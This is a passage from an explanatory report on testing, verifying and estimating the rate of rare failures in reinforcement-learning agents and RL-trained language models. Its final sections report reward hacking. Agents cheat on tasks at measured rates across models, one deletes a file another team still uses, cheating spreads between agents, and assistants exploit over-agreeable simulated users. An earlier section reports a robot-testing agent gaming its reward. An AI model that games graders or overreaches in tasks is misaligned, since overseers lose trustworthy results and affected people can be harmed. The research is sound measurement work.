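The tester chose the most dangerous poses available, so one fall in 33 episodes does not mean that the agent falls 3% of the time in normal use. Uesato and colleagues estimate the true rate with importance sampling, which they apply to starting states and Dejavu applies to actions. They weight each failure by how often its starting state occurs in normal use, divided by how often the tester chose that state.

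Suppose one pose in 1,000 is awkward, and the agent falls only in episodes that start from an awkward pose, and in 10% of those. Its failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. A tester who picks awkward poses half the time will see about 50 falls in 1,000 episodes. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a fall, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. With random testing, 1,000 episodes would most likely contain no falls.

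If the tester knew each start's failure probability f, the most precise estimate of the failure rate would come from choosing starts in proportion to their normal frequency times √f. Relative to its normal frequency, a start four times as likely to fail would be sampled only twice as often. Uesato and colleagues use the predictor's estimate in place of f. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% probability, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for random testing, and 750 for driving, compared with 11,000. The savings are much smaller than for finding a single failure because the tester must sample every important kind of failure.

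The estimates can also help choose a checkpoint. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so the tester had no way to choose among those. With the predictor, the tester found failures in the weaker versions quickly and picked one that was over three times as reliable. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, and the final version was not a particularly safe choice. Falls were so rare by then that training did little to make them rarer.

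### When the finished agent fails in a new way

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. Suppose a second kind of awkward pose is as common and as dangerous as the first, but earlier versions handled it well. The predictor rates it as nearly harmless, so the tester picks it only once in 100,000 episodes. The true failure rate is now 2 in 10,000. In 999 out of 1,000 test series of 1,000 episodes each, the tester sees no fall from the second kind of pose and estimates the rate at about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate. In the remaining series, a single such fall has a weight of 100 and adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all series is correct. If the tester never picks the second kind of pose, even the average is wrong.

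Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest running random tests alongside the directed ones. They note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate danger, and their humanoid predictor gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its data. In their two tasks, the estimates agreed with failure rates they had measured separately in millions of random episodes, but that check isn't available to someone who adopts the method to avoid running so many episodes.

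Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the failure predictor on a different task, in which a car has to brake before an obstacle. In the harder version, where a patch of road has varying friction, random testing needed 22,252 episodes on average to find a crash and the predictor needed 36. But the predictor's performance varied a lot between training runs. Policies do not improve steadily, so failures from late in training may be very different from those of the final policy. Smaller policy updates helped only slightly.

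They therefore also fitted a probability distribution to the starting conditions of past failures and drew new tests from it. Testers can add cases from experts or real accidents to this distribution, and update it whenever they find a new failure. Used alone, this method needed 4 episodes on the harder task but 3,991 on the easier one, where the predictor needed 6. Alternating between the two methods took 5 episodes on the harder task and 3 on the easier one. None of these methods helps find a kind of failure that is missing from both the records and the experts' suggestions, except by chance.

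Directed testing is also much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 episodes, half from awkward poses and half from ordinary ones, and sees no falls. By the 3/N rule, the fall rate for each kind of pose is at most 3 in 5,000, or 6 in 10,000. Awkward poses are so rare in normal use that they add less than one in a million to the overall rate. But ordinary poses make up nearly all episodes, so the overall rate could still be 6 in 10,000. With 10,000 random tests and no falls, the limit would have been 3 in 10,000. The tester can claim a lower limit only by trusting the predictor's estimate that ordinary poses are safe.

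Searching over starting states doesn't help find the delivery robot's crash. Every trip starts at the depot, so the tester can only repeat the same start, as random testing already does.

### A second agent as the tester

In a simulator, the tester can control events during the episode as well as the starting state. Adaptive stress testing treats choosing these disturbances as a separate reinforcement learning task. The testing agent earns a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances it used are likely, so that it looks for plausible accidents. Early work applied this method to aircraft collision avoidance systems. The adversaries that beat KataGo learned in a similar way, with winning as the reward.

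*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a mobile robot that carries parts around a factory. The testing agent controls a simulated worker's walking speed and direction, and tries to cause a collision. Collisions don't count if the robot is standing still or if the worker runs into it from behind. The robot's controller plans its movements with a mathematical model instead of a learned policy, but the test treats the controller as a black box and would work the same way on a learned policy.

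The best version of the tester caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons. One type of collision resulted from a gap between the fields covered by the robot's laser scanners. However, the tester often kept finding the same kind of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into up to nine types. Across nine test settings, the tester found more types than random walking in four and fewer in one.

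Huck and colleagues' first reward function also had a problem familiar from ordinary reinforcement learning. The tester received a small reward at every step for being close to the moving robot. It learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step back until the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out, which earned more than a collision would have. They fixed this by rewarding only the single most dangerous moment of each episode. Without that fix, a developer might have taken the lack of collisions as evidence that the robot was safe.

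A tester that controls chance events could quickly find the delivery robot's crash if the simulator includes it. Suppose a random event makes the robot crash on 1 in 10,000 trips. If the tester triggers the event on half of all trips and gives each crash a weight of 0.0002, a few dozen trips give a good estimate of the crash rate. However, the developers have to know the event's real frequency to enter it into the simulator.

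### Searching when every reward is high

Many testing tools look for starting states that give a low reward and then explore nearby ones. According to Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, this stops working once an agent is good. In Cart Pole, for example, an episode ends successfully after 500 steps and the reward is the number of steps, so every successful test scores 500, whether the agent barely succeeded or never came close to failing.

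Prior Random Testing (PRT) ignores rewards. It uses the tester's knowledge of what makes the task hard and otherwise spreads the tests as evenly as possible. Suppose a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8. The midpoint between them is 0.25 from the nearest test, while 0 is 0.3 away, so the next test will be at or near 0. Finding the point farthest from all earlier tests is computationally hard when there are many settings. PRT therefore chooses a value for one setting at a time, and after each choice it considers only the earlier tests with similar values for that setting.

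This procedure tends to try extreme values first, which suits tasks where the extremes are hardest, such as balancing a pole that starts out tilted on a fast-moving cart. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the hardest start should be standing still at the bottom. For that task, Lin and colleagues rearranged the range so that PRT tries the middle first.

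They tested agents that failed in fewer than 1% of random tests and averaged the cost of finding the first failure over 20 repetitions:

| Task | Failures per 100,000 random tests | Tests needed: random | Tests needed: PRT | Tests needed: best of four other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 533 | 70 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
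| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,117 |

PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. On the first two tasks, all four of the more elaborate tools did worse than random testing. In Lunar Lander, some safe landings earn low rewards, which can lead a reward-guided search to safe landings instead of failures. In Mountain Car, by contrast, low-reward starts surround the failures, and MDPFuzz, a reward-guided tool, needed only 96 tests. PRT's starting assumption was also slightly off there, because the failures lay to one side of the valley floor. On Humanoid, where the robot has to walk, PRT's lead over two of the other tools could be due to chance.

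These reductions are far smaller than the 3,100-fold one in Uesato and colleagues' humanoid experiment. But PRT needs no training records, and the agents it was tested on failed much more often to begin with, which leaves less room for improvement.

Lin and colleagues then mapped the failures of nine agents, trained with eight different algorithms, on the first three tasks. Most failures formed solid blocks in the regions they had expected to be hard, whatever the training algorithm. A tester who finds one failure in such a block can easily find more nearby. Other, isolated failures were scattered among starts that the agent handled well, and PRT finds these only because it eventually covers the whole range. Lin and colleagues could not map Humanoid this way because it has 47 settings, and trying just two values of each would take about 140 trillion tests.

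They also ran every test with the same random seed, so chance events in the simulator did not vary between repetitions. This makes a test reproducible, but the search covers only starting states, as Uesato and colleagues' search does, so PRT would not find the delivery robot's crash either.

### Proofs about a single decision

Testing a policy always leaves some starting states untested, whereas formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all of them at once. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from proofs about what happens over many steps. A typical single-decision proof would show that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within a given distance of the true one.

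One way to rule out hidden failures is to compute bounds on a network's output for a range of inputs. Suppose that two units in the network both equal the input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and that the output is the first unit minus the second plus 0.3. The output is always 0.3, but a simple bounding method treats the two units as if they could vary independently, so it gives bounds of −0.7 and 1.3. If a robot is safe whenever the output is positive, these bounds don't prove that it is safe. Dividing the range of x into quarters gives bounds of 0.05 and 0.55 in each quarter, which proves that the output is always positive.

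The bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so a proof based on them is valid. If the bounds include unsafe outputs, the policy may still be safe, and the verifier has to divide the input range further. Dividing the range of each of 10 inputs into quarters makes about a million pieces. Exact methods translate the network into logical constraints and search for a violation, but their worst-case running time also grows exponentially with the size of the network. The problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast for every network is unlikely to exist.

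Marzari and colleagues consider tools that check one decision at a time the most mature, partly because they need no model of the environment. Without such a model, these tools can't rule out failures that build up over time. For example, a robot that never drives straight at a visible obstacle may still manoeuvre itself into a corner where every available action leads to a collision.

### Bounding the failure probability over several steps

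Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine bounds on the policy network with a model of the environment. The environment model has to be known and deterministic. Randomness comes from faults in carrying out the policy's actions. In their experiments, every action has a 20% chance of happening twice. The method, called MOSAIC, works as follows:

1. Divide the possible starting states into boxes, each of which gives a range for every variable, such as a pole's angle and speed.
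2. Use bounds on the network's output to split each box into smaller boxes in which the policy always takes the same action.
3. For each smaller box and each possible fault, compute a new box that is sure to contain every state that could come next.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of time steps, but stop following a box once it overlaps with the failure states.
5. Compute the highest probability of failure from each starting box, assuming the worst about where in a box the true state lies.
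6. Split the starting boxes with high failure probabilities and recompute them, to get tighter bounds.

The boxes and the moves between them form a finite MDP, whose choices represent uncertainty about the exact state. Solving it gives each starting box an upper bound on the probability of failure that holds for all of the box's infinitely many states. If failure from a box requires a fault on both of the first two steps, the bound is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If none of the computed boxes contains a failure state, the bound is zero, so the model has no failure within that number of steps.

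Bacci and Parker applied this to a pendulum and to cart-pole, each controlled by a deep Q-network with three layers of 64 units. For the pendulum, they proved a failure probability of zero for a large part of the starting states, and splitting boxes revealed more safe areas. But they could only analyze 7 steps ahead, while training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. The 7-step pendulum analysis took about 50 minutes and produced about 160,000 boxes before refinement.

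The horizon is short partly because errors accumulate. Each new box has to contain every state that could follow, so it usually also contains some impossible ones, and the next box has to allow for those too. If the boxes grew 20% wider per step, they would be 3.6 times as wide after 7 steps and 80 million times as wide after 100. Splitting the boxes keeps them small but increases their number.

A less demanding approach estimates the probability of failure instead of proving that failures can't occur. Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, run the policy many times and sort the robot's situations into a few risk levels, such as being 2 to 3 metres from the nearest obstacle. They count how often the robot moves from each level to each other level or to a crash, and a verification program computes failure probabilities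 from these frequencies. The calculation is exact, but the frequencies are estimates, and a crash that never occurred in the recorded runs is assigned a probability of zero.

### Certificates

A certificate can cover an unlimited number of steps without following the states forward. It is a function B that gives a number to every state and meets four conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at most 1 in every starting state.
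- B is at least β in every unsafe state.
- Under the policy, the average value of B after the next step is never higher than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/β. Suppose each episode stops when it reaches an unsafe state. The average of B starts at 1 or less and cannot rise. If a fraction q of episodes reach an unsafe state, they alone contribute at least qβ to the average, so q is at most 1/β. The bound on Dejavu's betting game follows from the same reasoning.

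For example, suppose a robot starts 5 steps from a ledge. Each move takes it one step further away with probability 0.9 and one step closer with probability 0.1. Let B = 9⁵⁻ᵈ, where d is the robot's distance from the ledge in steps. B is 1 at the start and 9⁵ = 59,049 at the ledge. A move away divides B by 9 and a move closer multiplies it by 9, so the average value of B after one move equals its current value (0.9/9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1). The robot therefore has at most a 1 in 59,049 chance of ever going over the ledge. Random testing would need about 177,000 episodes without a fall to support the same limit with 95% confidence, and the result would apply only to episodes of the tested length.

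Designers usually want the robot to reach a goal as well as avoid the ledge. A certificate for both requires B to drop by at least some fixed amount on average at every step before the goal. Since B can't be negative, it can't keep dropping this way forever, so the episode must end at the goal or in an unsafe state. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses certificates of this kind to guarantee that the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. If the goal is 10 steps from the ledge, replacing 9 with 3 in the example gives a function that drops by 40% on average at each step. The robot then reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − 1/243. This is a weaker bound on the chance of going over the ledge than 9 gives, but it also rules out wandering forever.

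A valid certificate is a proof however it was found, but finding one is hard, especially by hand for nonlinear systems or neural policies (*VeRecycle*, 2025). Researchers therefore often train a second network to act as the certificate. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a candidate network on a grid of states, then checks whether it meets the certificate conditions everywhere. If it doesn't, the method adds the states where it fails to the training data, makes the grid finer and tries again. If time runs out, the result is "unknown", which doesn't mean that the policy is unsafe.

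Zhi and colleagues' certificates bound the total reward rather than the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose that, in every state, a function h is at least as large as the next reward plus the average of h in the next state, and that h is never negative when the episode ends. Then the expected return is at most the value of h at the start. This condition is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy with an inequality instead of an equality, so h need not be the exact value function. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound in a similar way. They also bound the probability that the return falls far below its average, which is more relevant to rare crashes than a bound on the average itself. The analysis allows for noisy sensors but assumes the environment itself has no randomness.

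### Value functions as certificates

The value function an agent learns already has some of the properties a certificate needs. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a suitable reward, a policy's value function can be turned into a certificate. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step once it reaches its goal and nothing before, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The value is 10 at the goal, 9 one step before it and 8.1 two steps before it. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 0, 1 and 1.9, so the result falls with every step towards the goal.

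The theorem applies to policies that meet a requirement with probability 1, so it does not give bounds such as 1 in 10,000. It also concerns the exact value function, which the experiments computed for a small grid world. A neural network's estimate might not pass the check. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the goal is up to 500 steps away on average, the proof guarantees a fall of only about 0.00007 per step, on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger error in the estimates could make the function appear to rise where it should fall.

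*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a certificate more broadly, as any function that never exceeds the true probability of reaching the goal safely. It proposes a modified Bellman equation for learning such a function when the environment's equations are unknown. But a function estimated from samples has sampling error, so it may exceed the true probability.

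### How large a system can be verified?

Proofs that cover more than one decision remain limited to small problems. The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists only three methods that analyse many steps, compared with more than a dozen for single decisions. Bacci and Parker's pendulum problem has two state variables, and their cart-pole problem has four. Zhi and colleagues tested their method on four classic control problems, including cart-pole. By comparison, the humanoid agent that fell once in 110,000 episodes receives 67 numbers at every step and acts for up to 1,000 steps.

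Developers can avoid analysing a large policy by putting a smaller, verified component between it and the machine. The component checks each action the policy proposes against a certificate or a precomputed table of safe actions, known as a shield, and replaces any action that fails. The guarantee holds however the policy was trained. Marzari and colleagues point out that someone still has to verify the component, and often has to learn the certificate from data first. Most demonstrations of shields have used small tasks with discrete states.

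The component also relies on a model of the task. If the delivery robot's model gives the short route a crash probability of 1 in 10,000, the component can enforce any limit on crashes without a single test trip. But it will allow the short route every time if the model leaves out the possibility of a crash.

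## Do the same limits apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. An MDP describes this second stage as follows:

- The starting state is the prompt, and the initial-state distribution is the mix of prompts used in training.
- The state is the prompt plus everything that has followed it.
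- An action is the next token (a word or part of one). Some analyses treat a tool call, or even the whole response, as one action.
- The reward is usually a single score for the finished response. It comes from a grader, such as a set of unit tests or a model trained on human preferences.
- The training tasks, the software in which tools run and the graders together act as the simulator.

In plain text generation, the transitions are known exactly because each action adds a token to the text. A simulator gap can arise only in the prompts and the grader. Graders are often imperfect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and that unit tests are always incomplete. The US standards agency NIST warns that models may converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward unless developers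 design training tasks carefully. Once the model uses tools or talks to people, some transitions are no longer known exactly either.

### Starting from a capable model

A robot that begins with random actions may never find the reward. A pretrained model already gives good answers some of the time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with response coverage, the average over prompts of

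1 / (probability of an optimal response)

Lower coverage is better. If the model succeeds 50% of the time on half the prompts and 0.1% of the time on the rest, its coverage is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, so the hard prompts account for nearly all of it. If the model can never produce an optimal response to some prompt, its coverage is infinite.

Many developers also subtract from the reward a penalty of 1/η times the KL divergence between the new policy and the pretrained model. If the network can represent any policy, the best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(ηr), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, while all other answers have a reward of 0. The best policy gives the correct answer 13% of the time for η = 5 and 96% for η = 10.

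The penalty does not remove rare failures that the grader accepts. Suppose the model also cheats on one attempt in 100,000 before training, and the grader gives the cheat a reward of 1. Correct answers are 100 times as common as cheats both before and after training. But for η = 10, both become about 950 times as common as they were before training, so the best policy cheats on almost 1% of attempts.

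### Does PPO- or GRPO-style training reach the optimum?

Training can be slow even with good coverage. Huang and colleagues constructed a task with one prompt on which the pretrained model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. The number of updates that REINFORCE with exact gradients needs to stay within ε of the optimum grows like e^(c/√ε), where c is a positive constant. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value therefore roughly squares the number of updates. The average reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best response and its contribution to the gradient both first fall to almost nothing.

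A KL penalty does not prevent this at any strength. A strong penalty keeps the policy too close to the pretrained model to become nearly optimal, and a weak one takes effect only after the best response's probability has fallen almost to zero.

Their solution is to keep the penalty strong but regularly replace the reference model with the latest policy. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(ηr) again, so ten exact rounds with η = 1 produce the same policy as one with η = 10. After t exact rounds, the gap to the optimum is at most

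ln(C) / (ηt)

where C is the pretrained model's coverage. With C = 1,000 and η = 1, a gap of 0.01 takes at most 691 rounds.

Huang and colleagues proved that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO approach the global optimum this way. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group average, so it needs no critic. For PPO without clipping, the number of gradient steps is of order CB³/ε³, where B depends on the size of the features and rewards. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, C/ε³ alone is a billion. The proof assumes that the policy is a softmax linear in fixed features, that rewards are linear in the same features, and that each response is a single action. It therefore doesn't cover training a full network, or an agent that has to react to the results of its tool calls.

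Results for algorithms closer to standard PPO usually give weaker guarantees. PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates and clips the objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much at once. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) lists clipping, data reuse and the bias of PPO's substitute objective as reasons why there is little theory about PPO. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) covers clipping, batch reuse and a critic that is still learning, but guarantees only a nearly stationary point.

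The results for GRPO are similarly mixed:

- *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves convergence to a set of optimal parameters instead of a single point. The result requires shrinking step sizes and holds only in the limit of infinitely many updates.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the success rate converges to a fixed value above the reference model's, if it starts close enough to that value and the KL penalty is strong enough. The fixed value can be below 100%.
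- *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) allows each update to be inexact. Its GRPO variant then approaches a neighbourhood of the optimal policy, whose size depends on the approximation error.

GRPO usually divides each reward difference by the group's standard deviation. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a variant with this division converges at the same 1/√T rate as REINFORCE, but with smaller constants. However, *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) finds that the division makes the steps too large as the success rate nears 100%, and suggests that this is why training sometimes stalls below that level.

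### When a wrong reward does no harm

All these theorems concern the reward the grader gives. Stopping training early can limit the damage from a bad grader, but Shang and colleagues show that the damage also depends on which responses the grader gets wrong.

Errors can be harmless if they affect only responses that the initial model almost never gives, since such responses contribute little to the gradient. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors hardly change the outcome even if training uses exact gradients, but their bound weakens quickly as training continues. With rewards between −1 and 1 and feature vectors of length 1, the bound guarantees that the final policies are within a total variation distance of 0.01 only if the initial probability of the misjudged responses is below about one in two million for a training time of 1, or one in 50 billion for a training time of 2.

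"Harmless" here refers to the policy as a whole. A distance of 0.01 still allows the probability of one response to differ by a percentage point, which is 1,000 times a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. By the same theorem, a correct penalty for a very rare response also hardly changes the policy. The cheat in the earlier example becomes common at the optimum, but it might still be almost as rare as before after a short training run.

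Other grading errors can help training. In Mei and colleagues' example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the second-best action slowed training by attracting most of the probability. If the grader mistakenly gave that action a reward of 0.1, only the best action would have an advantage. Shang and colleagues prove that middling responses can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, so underrating them can speed up progress on the true reward. In practice, giving partial credit can hurt training if the initial model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

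They also used the theory to evaluate reward models by giving more weight to the ranking errors that should do the most harm. The new scores were usually better than plain ranking accuracy at predicting how well a language model performed after training, but their correlation with performance was sometimes still weak. The theory assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a linear softmax policy.

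### Simulated users

Training an assistant to hold long conversations requires a source of user messages. Developers can replay recorded conversations, but then the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. They can also use a second language model as a simulated user.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a version of the simulation lemma for conversations of H turns. Let δ be the sum of absolute differences between the real and simulated users' response probabilities, averaged over real conversations. If δ is the same at every turn and rewards are at most 1 in size, the policy's real and simulated returns differ by at most

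δ · H(H + 1)/2

With δ = 0.02, the bound is 1.1 for 10 turns and 4.2 for 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it.

The simulated users that Wang and colleagues examined were too agreeable. They accepted wrong answers or revealed the correct one too early, and the assistant learned to exploit this instead of solving the task. The researchers therefore first trained the simulated user on real human conversations. Assistants trained with this user did better than those trained with a user simulated by prompting alone, and those trained on fixed logs did worst.

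This only narrows the gap, because recorded conversations show how people reacted to earlier assistants, and a new assistant may lead people into exchanges that the records do not contain. The learned simulators for legged robots had the same weakness because their recordings contained no falls.

### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 100,000 prompts. A test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no failures (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90), but a million uses will produce ten on average. By the 3/N rule, a clean test of that size is compatible with up to about 300 failures per million uses.

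Language models have one advantage over the delivery robot. Its crash-free record contains only identical trips, but a model assigns a probability to every possible response, including those it did not give. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to extrapolate from small tests:

1. For each test prompt, compute the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
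2. Take the ten highest probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line to −log(−log p) against log n, where 1/n is the fraction of prompts with a probability at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, if the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast p for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is then about 1.7%.

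Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Some misses were very large, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50.

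In most of these tests, the behaviour was one specific sentence, and calculating its probability takes little computation. Real failures can take many forms, and estimating their probability requires sampling many responses to each prompt. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it on users who change their requests in response to the model.

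Repeated sampling matters because the same prompt can produce both safe and harmful responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests:

| Model | Requests with a harmful response: single most likely response | Requests with a harmful response: 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
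| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A second model classified each response as harmful or harmless, so these figures depend heavily on that model's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would put about 63% of requests in the last column.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed, drawing responses from an altered model that gives harmful ones more often. They can calculate the weights that correct for this because both models assign a probability to every response. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, ordinary sampling with the same number of samples would find no harmful responses 95% of the time. However, harmless rewording of a request sometimes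 changed the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts.

Test prompts may also differ from those that users write. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most safety tests are unrepresentative and easy for a model to recognise as tests. Their method at OpenAI takes past users' conversations and replays them with the new model. In a study of GPT-5.4, it correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, according to the forum post of the same title. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and some by a factor of about 10, based on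 about 1.3 million conversations.

Even that many conversations would probably not include a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection to the method.

### How often do agents cheat?

Some failures are common enough to measure directly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists the other results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

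Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a wide confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also depends on which scenarios are chosen, just as a robot's average return depends on where its episodes start.

Other tests give very different rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts. An earlier audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts, and another in 0.3% of all logs from a similar benchmark. Explicitly warning the models not to cheat reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

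What an agent has already seen can matter even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When these agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Repeating a test that always starts with an empty record would not reveal this effect.

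Measured rates also depend on whether the tester notices the cheating. Because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses them. This makes the count reliable for those loopholes, but an agent may also find others.
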